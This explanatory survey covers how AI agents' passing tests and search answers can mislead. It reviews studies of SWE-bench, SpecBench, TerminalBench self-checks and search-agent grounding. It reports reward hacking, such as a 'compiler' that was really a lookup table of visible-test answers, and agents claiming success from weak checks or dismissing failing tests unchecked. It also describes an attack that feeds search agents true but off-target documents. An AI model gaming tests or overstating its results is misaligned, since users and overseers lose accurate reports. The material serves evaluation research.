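The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than the 19.78% in Yu and colleagues' study of the same benchmark. One reason may be better agents, since Yao and colleagues used only GPT-5.6 on this benchmark, while the earlier patches came from 30 older systems. Another may be that SWE-ABS is stricter, because it takes expected results from the official solution. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on the three benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified and Pro, it rejected 248 passing attempts, and their own method, TestJack, rejected only about half of those.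 Without a human ruling on the disputed cases, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from SWE-ABS being too strict and how much from TestJack missing faults.

### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers of a software project may reject a patch that behaves correctly if the code is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, examined whether maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.

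For a METR study, four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They said they would accept only 68% of the human-written patches. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so it would report a rate of 34% as 50%.

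After adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. Only the first two are evidence that the tests missed wrong behaviour, so the rejections don't show that half of the patches don't work. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more cases in which its patches did not solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now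 passed and had only quality problems. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models.

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automated tools they normally use, and they might have recognised some of the old human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations behind.

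Almost a third of the human patches that projects had once accepted did not pass a second review, which also suggests that maintainer approval is an unstable standard. Standards may have changed since then, or two maintainers may disagree. METR tried a softer measure, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the automated tests, so minor objections don't account for the whole gap.

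Passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is ready to merge, mostly because merging has requirements that no test checks. It is better evidence that the patch fixes the bug, although METR's review also found patches that passed the tests without fixing it.

### Visible and hidden tests

Developers often show a coding agent the tests that will grade its work, and the agent can keep changing its program until they pass. SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the agent can see some of the tests. Its 30 large programming tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination.

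The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both the visible and hidden tests, so a complete solution should have no gap between its two scores. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps.

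Larger projects had worse gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks were difficult, and some large ones split neatly into independent parts.

In one database task, the visible tests checked separately that the program could combine two tables, group rows and filter the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each operation and passed every visible test. When a hidden test required all three in a single query, the grouping code could not find the columns that the combining code had added. The program passed only 35% of the hidden tests, but there were only 11 of them, so each one had a large effect on the score.

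Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent earned a good score without doing what the user wanted. In one clear case, an agent asked to build a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

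Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures resembled the database program, where the agent had built real features that didn't work together. Both kinds of failure can lead a reader of the agent's report to think the product works, because the visible results are perfect, but they need different remedies. Showing the agent more tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has no signal that it is needed, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

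SpecBench also tested a different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. This compiler had passed a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs that developers use to check real compilers. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the additional failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The well-known collection checks that valid programs produce the right output but never checks that invalid ones produce an error, so passing it was evidence only of how the compiler handles valid programs.

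SpecBench's hidden tests also have a limited scope. A small gap means that an agent's program handled the combinations Zhao and colleagues thought to include, and they warn against treating that result as proof that the program is correct.

### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also reject correct work, and evidence from benchmarks suggests this is common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for additional features that it had not asked for.

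One task asked for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's values. The official tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the task description did not mention, so a good solution that used another name would fail with an import error. Another task described one of three bugs that the original developer had fixed together, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

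Treating such a FAIL as proof that the agent did not fix the bug is a scope error in the opposite direction. The import error shows only that a function with a certain name is missing, not what the diagram tool does.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, where over-strict tests are most likely to turn up, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit is also a poor way to find weak tests, because a task whose tests accept any solution would not have produced the failures that got it selected.

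After that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher then made the final decision on each one, counting 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and by their labels 249 were broken.

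This audit counts weak and strict tests separately. Its categories include tests that are too strict, task descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Only the last of these lets incomplete work pass. The investigation with AI agents put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Most of the other faults make agents look worse than they are.

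These percentages are lower than the 29.2% of passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro that Yao and colleagues found broke a requirement, but OpenAI counted tasks, while Yao and colleagues counted attempts and searched each one for a fault. OpenAI also looked closely only at the tasks its filter had flagged, and classified each by its main problem. A test suite can look reasonable to an engineer and still miss the mistake an agent makes. Yu and colleagues report in their conference slides on SWE-ABS that stronger tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 of the 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks they tried, which also suggests that reading the tests finds fewer gaps than trying real patches against them.

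## What an agent's own passing checks are worth

A coding agent usually can't see the tests that will grade its work, so it writes and runs its own. When it reports that "all tests pass", it often means tests it wrote a few minutes earlier. Researchers use the term "self-verification" for the checks an agent runs on its own finished work before it stops. To measure what such a check is worth, researchers need to know its result and whether the work was correct when the check ran. Correctness at that point is harder to determine because the agent may change its work afterwards.

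### Replaying the first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues solved this problem in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* by rebuilding each agent's work as it stood before the first check. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They then processed each transcript in three steps:

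1. Three LLM judges found the earliest command after which the agent had a complete solution, meaning one it could have submitted, right or wrong.
2. The judges recorded whether the agent's first round of checks on that solution exposed an error, exposed no error, or gave no usable result, for example because a test timed out.
3. The researchers reran the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests.

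One task was to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in a language that a computer can check. The agent wrote its first complete proof and ran the compiler, which rejected it. That proof also failed the official tests when replayed, so the rejection was correct. The agent corrected one step, and the final version passed.

| Measure | Question it answers | Mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
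| Verification trigger rate | How often does an agent check its complete solution? | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | How often do those checks give a usable result? | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Error detection rate | If the solution is wrong, how often do the checks expose an error? | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct pass rate | If the solution is correct, how often do they expose no error? | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
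| Error-signal precision | If they expose an error, how often is the solution wrong? | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Verification pass reliability | If they expose no error, how often is the solution correct? | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair success rate | If they expose a real error, how often is the final solution correct? | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Agents almost always checked their work, although the software that ran them included no instruction to check, so reminding them would achieve little by itself. The checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct only about half the time.

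Two of the judges' rules affect these figures. A narrow check counted as a pass, so an agent that only confirmed that a file existed could receive "no error". A visible error counted as detected even if the agent overlooked it, so the detection rate may be higher than the share of errors the agents noticed. The judges also made mistakes. Their accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on 20 transcripts with human-checked labels, so Luo and colleagues used a majority vote.

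The figures are for the first round of checks, not the last one before the agent reports to the user. On average, 31.93% of first solutions were correct, compared with 57.34% of final ones, so the 51.52% figure is not the chance that a finished job is correct when its last check passed.

### Why an error signal was worth more than a clean check

The chance that a solution is correct after a clean check depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of solutions that start out correct, c the correct pass rate and d the error detection rate. Correct solutions with a clean check make up p × c of the total, and wrong solutions with a clean check make up (1 − p) × (1 − d). Ignoring the few checks with no usable result,

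P(correct | no error) = pc / [pc + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The study's average rates are c = 0.9025 and d = 0.6143. Suppose agents produce 1,000 solutions, of which 310 are correct. About 280 of the correct solutions and 266 of the 690 wrong ones get a clean check. A solution with a clean check therefore has a 280/546, or 0.51, chance of being correct. If 700 of the solutions were correct instead, about 632 correct ones and 116 wrong ones would get a clean check with the same checks, and the chance would rise to 0.85.

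The same arithmetic explains why error signals were so reliable. Checks raised an error on only about one in ten correct solutions, while they gave a clean result on almost four in ten wrong ones. Most solutions were also wrong, which made an error signal more likely to be right. With 310 correct solutions, about 93% of error signals are right. With 700, only 73% would be, compared with 85% of clean results. Error signals were therefore more reliable than clean results partly because the benchmark was hard for these agents.

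Odds can separate how informative the check is from how good the work is. Let c be the share of correct solutions that get a clean check, and d the share of wrong solutions that get an error signal. A clean check multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by c/(1 − d), or about 2.3, while an error signal multiplies the odds that it is wrong by d/(1 − c), or about 6.3.

These calculations are approximate because they apply the formula to averages over ten models. With the mean starting share of 0.3193, the formula gives 52.3%, compared with a measured 51.52%. It fits individual models better. For Opus 4.8, it gives 67.4%, compared with a measured 67.32%.

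The results for individual models also show that a clean check is little evidence of good checking. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, exposed 69.75% of its wrong solutions, while Opus 4.8 exposed only 57.79%, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler. Yet a solution that passed Qwen3.5-9B's own check had a 30% chance of being correct, against 67% for Opus 4.8, because only 12% of Qwen's first solutions were correct, compared with 49% of Opus's.

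Newer agents show a similar pattern. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, asked ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to build 73 software features in stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code, and nobody told the agent whether that code had passed the hidden tests. After a stage that had passed, 70.2% of next stages met the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 71.3% of those where the agent's own last test had passed. After a failed stage, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. For someone who already knew the previous stage's result, learning that the agent's own test had passed would raise the predicted chance of success by one or two percentage points.

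Failing tests were much weaker evidence of faulty code in *FeatureArc* than on TerminalBench. When an agent stopped with its own last test failing, its code passed the hidden tests for that stage 45.2% of the time. The results probably differ because Luo and colleagues examined the first check, while Wang and colleagues examined the last one, after the agents had had a chance to fix the errors they took seriously. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those stages.

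### Easier substitutes and shared mistakes

An agent's own check can pass a wrong solution because it tests something easier than the requirement or repeats the mistake in the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* has examples of both.

One task in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* was to fix lines that ran into the margin of a document by replacing words with synonyms from a supplied list. Kimi-K2.7-Code recompiled the document, saw no warnings about long lines and reported success. The official test failed the document because the agent had made replacements the list didn't allow. In another task, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. It confirmed that the new query gave the same output as the original and ran about 320 times faster. The official test compared the new query with an even faster reference solution and found it too slow.

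A mistake in an agent's work is harder to notice when its tests contain the same mistake, because the work then passes. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. It assumed the date always comes after the address. All 39 of its final tests passed, because none expected a match when the date came first. The official test included lines with the date first, and the pattern missed them.

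*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains this as a common-mode failure, a term from research on software reliability. If an agent misreads the request and bases both the program and the tests on that misreading, both will be wrong on the same inputs. A second agent that writes the tests can pick up the same misreading if it reads the first agent's code or explanations.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that grade other agents' solutions, and examined 16 graders that imposed conditions the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agent's own tests used only solutions that met the unjustified condition. One grader for a Django task rejected valid repairs made in an unexpected file, but the agent that wrote it had tested it only on a repair in the expected file. Testing it on bad solutions would not have exposed the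 fault either, because the grader would have rejected them, possibly for the wrong reason, and the test would have passed.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) ran a controlled experiment on mistakes shared by a program and its tests. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short programming tasks. They then asked each model for tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was in the conversation and 25% when it was not.

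The number of tests doesn't explain the gap, since four of the five models wrote more tests when the code was in the conversation. Those tests also ran about the same share of the program's lines as tests written without it. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests from the code didn't close the gap. Konstantinou and colleagues selected the faults that were hardest to expose, so both rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes. Even so, tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults, so separating the tests from the code solves only part of the problem.

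Tests that check something easier than the full claim may be more common than tests that repeat the code's own mistake. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune analysed 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect code for finite element analysis. The agents' tests covered too little in 73.1% of the runs, relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3%, and shared an error with the code in 28.5%. LLM judges assigned these labels, and a run could have more than one.

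Other studies suggest a larger role for misunderstanding. A test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong answer. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests and revises its code until they pass. In most of its failures, the code passed the system's own tests and failed the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues looked at 239 stages where the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests addressed every stated requirement and passed. None of these stages involved an earlier failure. In 54.4% of them, the main cause was wrong logic or a misread specification.

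### What an independent reviewer changed

If an agent's checks share its assumptions, an obvious remedy is to have another model do the checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compared 17 ways of organising checks, using seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In four of the 17, a separate model reviewed the finished work. The reviewer started with no memory of the project and could run its own checks but not change the files. It sent its findings to the coding agent, which revised its work.

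| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to run the finished work | 1.2 to 3.3 points | −1.1 to 3.9 points | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Message at the end rejecting the work | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Independent reviewer | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

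The rejection message went out whether or not the work was wrong. It sometimes helped, and in one run it led MiniMax-M2.5 to discover its mistaken assumption about dates. In another run, an independent reviewer found the same mistake by trying a line with the date first, and the agent corrected the pattern and passed. In a third case, an agent had translated an old accounting program into Python, and the translation had matched the original in the agent's own comparisons. The reviewer tried a purchase larger than the buyer's balance, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original record format had no room for. The agent reproduced the fault before fixing it.

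The gains are averages, and some models did slightly worse with a reviewer. A correct finding doesn't always lead to a repair. In one task, the reviewer identified a real fault, but the agent ran out of time before fixing it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether a reviewer only needs a fresh context or should be a different model. Its experiments always used Qwen3.7-Plus as the reviewer. Qwen3.7-Max, from the same family, gained between 10.7 and 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench but at most 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't settle the question. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune also tried separate agents for coding and testing. They estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed, compared with 78.8% for the best single-agent arrangement, though they describe this trial as exploratory.

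A second opinion isn't necessarily reliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to accept or reject finished code without telling them who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time. A reviewer that returns a failing example is probably more useful than one that only gives a verdict, because the agent can run the example to check whether the objection is right.

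Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much agents improved with feedback that was always based on hidden tests. Ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. On average they completed 51% of the chains. When they learned after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair their work, they completed 59%. The improvement ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points. The repairs sometimes did damage, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

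### Training agents to check their work

Luo and colleagues tried to train models to check their own solutions better. The usual approach is to have a stronger model, the teacher, solve tasks from start to finish and train a weaker model, the student, on the transcripts. Those transcripts show the teacher checking its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. Luo and colleagues instead have the student write the first complete solution. The teacher then checks it, repairs any faults and checks again. The researchers keep the transcripts that end in a correct solution and train the student only on the teacher's part.

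The teacher worked from detailed instructions that addressed both easier substitutes and shared mistakes. Evidence had to come from the real final product, after the last relevant change. The expected answer in a test could not come from the code under test. A successful compilation or the existence of a file counted as supporting evidence only when the required behaviour could not be tested more directly. If a check failed, the teacher had to work out whether the solution or the check was at fault before changing anything. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the student had to learn the behaviour from the examples.

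| Student model | Before training | Trained on whole teacher transcripts | Trained on the teacher's checks of student work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

These are success rates on TerminalBench 2.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which involves a different kind of task, training on whole teacher transcripts lowered the three models' scores by 6 to 26 points. With the new method, one model lost 2.2 points and the other two gained 2.2 and 4.3.

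Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. Of the 12.7-point average gain on TerminalBench, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agents did afterwards. The 7.2 points reflect both finding errors and repairing them, so they don't show how much stronger a passing check became as evidence after training.

### Checking the end state

An agent that changes something outside its own files often relies on a tool's reply to tell whether the change worked, but the reply may not match what the account or database now contains. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents report more accurately when they can look up the actual state. It planted false replies, some claiming success when the change had not happened and others claiming failure when it had. Each agent faced the same situations with and without the lookup. Because the false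 replies were planted, the results don't show how often tools give them in ordinary use.

Across 144 matched pairs of runs, the lookup reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a smaller experiment with 27 pairs, a tool completed only part of a change and its reply overstated the result. The lookup raised the accuracy of final claims in that experiment by 51.9 points.

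GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence from the lookup and could use it. Wang attributes the lack of improvement to the model's more conservative reports, which already avoided the incorrect claims. An agent can therefore avoid overstating a result by claiming less, without checking more, but then the user may not know whether the change took place.

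## Search agents that answer a nearby question

A search agent checks its answer by searching and reading pages, since it has no test suite to run. A page supports an answer only for the person, place, year or quantity it is about. The Academy Award example, in which an agent gave the film first announced instead of the official winner, comes from an experiment on how often accurate pages lead agents to wrong answers.

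### True pages that lead to a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who adds only true documents to the collection an agent searches, whereas most research on attacks against search agents assumes that the attacker plants false statements or hidden instructions. Each added document answers a question close to the user's, and the attack succeeds if the agent gives that answer to the user's question, a mistake they call "lazy grounding". A seller could benefit from the attack if its product meets all but one of a shopper's conditions, and a company could use it to lower a rival model's score on a public benchmark.

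In an invented example, a user asks how many people visited the Tolver Boat Museum in 2024. The correct figure is 38,500. A page about the museum correctly gives 41,000 for 2023.

1. The agent searches for the museum's name, "visitors" and "2024".
2. The page matches the museum and the subject, so it appears near the top of the results.
3. The agent answers 41,000 and cites the page.

The answer has to give a visitor count for the right museum in the right year. The page supports the museum and the count, but not the year. Anyone who opens the citation will find a real page with the number 41,000 on it, and may not notice the year.

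To create many such cases, Zhang and colleagues took benchmark questions with known answers and used GPT-5.4 to change one condition in each, such as a date range, a relationship or the quantity requested. One question was how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, and the answer is three. If the period starts in 2001, the answer is two. In a separate step, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to remove any altered question that was ambiguous, still had the original answer, or had a new answer that lacked support. They then wrote documents that answered the altered questions and mixed these documents into the agents' search results, without putting anything on the public web.

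They tested three models with the same tools on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question three times with ordinary search results and three times with the extra documents mixed in. The table gives the percentage accuracy without and then with the extra documents. The figure in brackets is the adoption rate, the percentage of runs with the extra documents that ended in the nearby question's answer.

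| Model | XBench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. It fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero in only six, none of which involved Gemini.

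The adoption rate includes mistakes that an agent might have made without the extra documents. A stricter version counts only questions that the model had answered correctly with ordinary results. On XBench, Tongyi gave the nearby answer to 20.7% of these, GPT-5 mini to 19.0% and Gemini to 6.7%. The difference may be partly due to how often the models opened the extra documents. In 100 XBench runs per model, extracts from these documents appeared in every run for both Tongyi and Gemini, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

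The experiment depends on the documents being true, and some may not have been. People checked 40 of the altered questions and confirmed that the new answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, but right for the altered question in only 34. An agent that adopted one of the other six answers still made a mistake, but it may have done so because it trusted a false document.

Filters for misinformation let these documents through because they are true. Removing them would also discard useful leads, since a page about a nearby question is often one. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose by 9.3 points with the extra documents. A defence therefore has to compare each page with the question. GPT-5 mini saw the document about Mercedes Sosa and answered two, while Tongyi noticed that the document covered 2001 to 2009, checked the list of albums against the user's dates, and correctly answered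 three.

Zhang and colleagues tested one defence of this kind, an instruction to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to identify what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The instruction cut GPT-5 mini's adoption rate on XBench from 20.7% to 14.3% and left its accuracy with ordinary results almost unchanged. But accuracy with the extra documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so in most cases where the agent avoided the nearby answer, it seems to have given another wrong answer instead.

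An agent can notice a mismatch and still give a wrong answer. For one question, Tongyi had to give a chemical's identification number in a database, and the extra documents gave its molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi identified the figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

Because the search was simulated, the results don't show whether such pages would rank highly in a real search engine. They also don't show how often agents make this mistake when nobody is attacking them, although last year's figures are common on the web. All three models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

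### Questions with several requirements

In the museum example, the agent overlooks one of three requirements. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents answer with a requirement still unchecked. They collected 215 questions, each with at least three independent requirements, from five benchmarks. They call it "illusory completion" when an agent stops and treats a question as solved although some requirement is unsupported or violated, and they call the resulting answer "underverified".

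To detect these answers, they built the Epistemic Ledger, a table that a language model fills in while reading an agent's transcript step by step. For each candidate answer k and requirement C, it records two things:

- E(k, C) is what the search results support: satisfied, refuted or unknown.
- B(k, C) is what the agent appears to believe: affirmed, denied or not addressed.

A final answer is underverified if E is not "satisfied" for at least one requirement. This applies the closed-world rule to a search, and a correct answer can still be underverified. Comparing E with B shows how the agent went wrong. Ko and colleagues found four patterns, and one run can contain several.

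| Pattern | Evidence for the requirement | The agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirmed |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Not denied |
| Stagnation | Unknown, with no change in the last three steps | No change in the last three steps |
| Premature exit | Unknown | Not addressed |

In one case, a search agent had to identify the rabbi who had worked for both Congregation Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Congregation Beth Israel in West Hartford. The agent found that Stephen Fuchs had been senior rabbi at Beth Israel. For Keneseth Israel, it found little more than a notice that Fuchs had officiated at a wedding there. It repeated almost the same search several times, then concluded that Fuchs had served both congregations. The correct answer was Abraham Feldman, who worked at Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and then at Beth Israel until 1968. The wedding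 notice was true and nobody had planted it, but the agent treated it as evidence that Fuchs had worked for Keneseth Israel when it showed only that he had officiated at a wedding there.

The next table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly and the percentage that ended in an underverified answer. ReAct and Search-o1 are methods that make a general model alternate between reasoning and searching, here used with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The other agents were trained specifically for search. The last two columns show results with LiveLedger, a tracker that Ko and colleagues added to three of the agents.

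| Agent | Correct | Underverified | Correct with LiveLedger | Underverified with LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 7.0 | 94.9 | – | – |
| Search-R1 | 13.0 | 93.5 | – | – |
| HybridDeepSearcher | 16.3 | 86.5 | – | – |
| DR-Tulu | 17.2 | 90.2 | – | – |
| WebExplorer | 36.3 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7 | 52.1 | 58.9 | 51.4 |
| Search-o1, 20b | 24.2 | 76.3 | – | – |
| ReAct, 20b | 36.3 | 62.8 | 41.4 | 57.7 |
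| Search-o1, 120b | 34.4 | 65.6 | – | – |
| ReAct, 120b | 39.1 | 76.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |

Even Tongyi, the most accurate agent, gave an underverified answer to about half of the questions. For 19.1% of the questions, its answer was correct but underverified, so a benchmark that grades only final answers would have given it full credit.

Better agents didn't make every kind of error less often. Tongyi left a requirement unaddressed in 33% of its runs, compared with 55% for ReAct with the smaller model, but it claimed without evidence that a requirement was met in 20%, compared with 7% for ReAct. Ko and colleagues suggest that longer searches address more requirements without necessarily establishing whether they are met.

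LiveLedger updates the evidence part of the ledger after each step and shows it to the agent before the agent decides what to do next. It helped most with ReAct and the larger model, where underverified answers fell by 26.5 percentage points and accuracy rose by 11.6 points. For Tongyi, underverified answers fell by only 0.7 points.

A much simpler change achieved most of the 26.5-point reduction. Ko and colleagues interrupted the same ReAct agent up to three times when it was about to answer, and had it continue from a sentence about checking every constraint. Underverified answers fell to 52.9%, compared with 49.8% with LiveLedger, but accuracy rose only to 41.3%, compared with 50.7%. The interruptions mostly led the agent to confirm answers that were already right, while agents with LiveLedger considered more candidates. The interruptions also added about 27 steps per question. LiveLedger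 reduced the number of steps, although updating the ledger takes additional computation.

The accuracy gain is stronger evidence for LiveLedger than the underverification result. In the 120b experiment, gpt-oss-120b maintained the tracker and later judged which answers were underverified, so it could have made the same mistake about a piece of evidence twice, whereas GPT-5 graded the accuracy. Human annotators agreed with the ledger's verdicts 93% of the time, but they checked only 30 questions, all from runs with fewer than six tool calls. They did not check longer runs, where it is harder to keep track of the evidence.

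### Answering before the evidence is good enough

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines when agents decide to answer. Its benchmark, SeekBench, counts the results of a search as good evidence if they are both clear and sufficient. An agent is overconfident if it answers without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it finds good evidence but never answers. Experts labelled 190 transcripts to develop the scheme, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 more from agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

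The basic agent was overconfident in 63.1% of transcripts. That fell to 51.1% with worked examples in its instructions, and to 35.3% for agents that had learned to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The agents trained this way were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, compared with 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence. Training also increased the share of overcautious runs from 3.0% to 8.5%. Search-R1 was overconfident least often, at 22.6%, and overcautious most often, at 18.7%.

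An accuracy of 31.6% is low for answers based on good evidence. One reason may be that GPT-4.1-mini judged each set of results against the search query that produced it, without seeing the user's question. If an agent searched for the museum's 2023 visitor numbers and found them, the evidence could count as clear and sufficient even though the user had asked about 2024. SeekBench may therefore miss some cases in which an agent answers too early. *SearchAtlas* (2026) instead measures what share of the requirements in the user's question appear in the searches behind the answer. This identifies requirements the agent never searched for, but a search for a requirement can still return nothing that supports it.

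Newer agents also stop too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an online store designed to steer them towards worse products. In its hardest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the user's stated conditions but wasn't the best one available. An agent can check those conditions on the product's own page, but it needs to consider all 88 pages of results to establish that the product is the best available. In a wider review of the store's transcripts, agents often declared they had searched enough, whether they had succeeded or failed.

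Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a search tool that kept returning useless results. The agents recognised this but continued searching until they had nearly used up their allowed actions. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to 16, agents that knew the limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, with no more success. The length of an agent's search is therefore poor evidence of how much it has found.

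### When "not found" supports "does not exist"

When a search returns nothing, the user has no page to check against the question. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026) describes an agent that had to confirm whether an event had taken place. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results, and told the user that the event had never happened, although it had. The agent had typed a person's display name into a filter that expected an ID, and the search tool returned an empty list instead of an error message. Another search had produced so much output that the tool saved it to a file, which the agent never opened.

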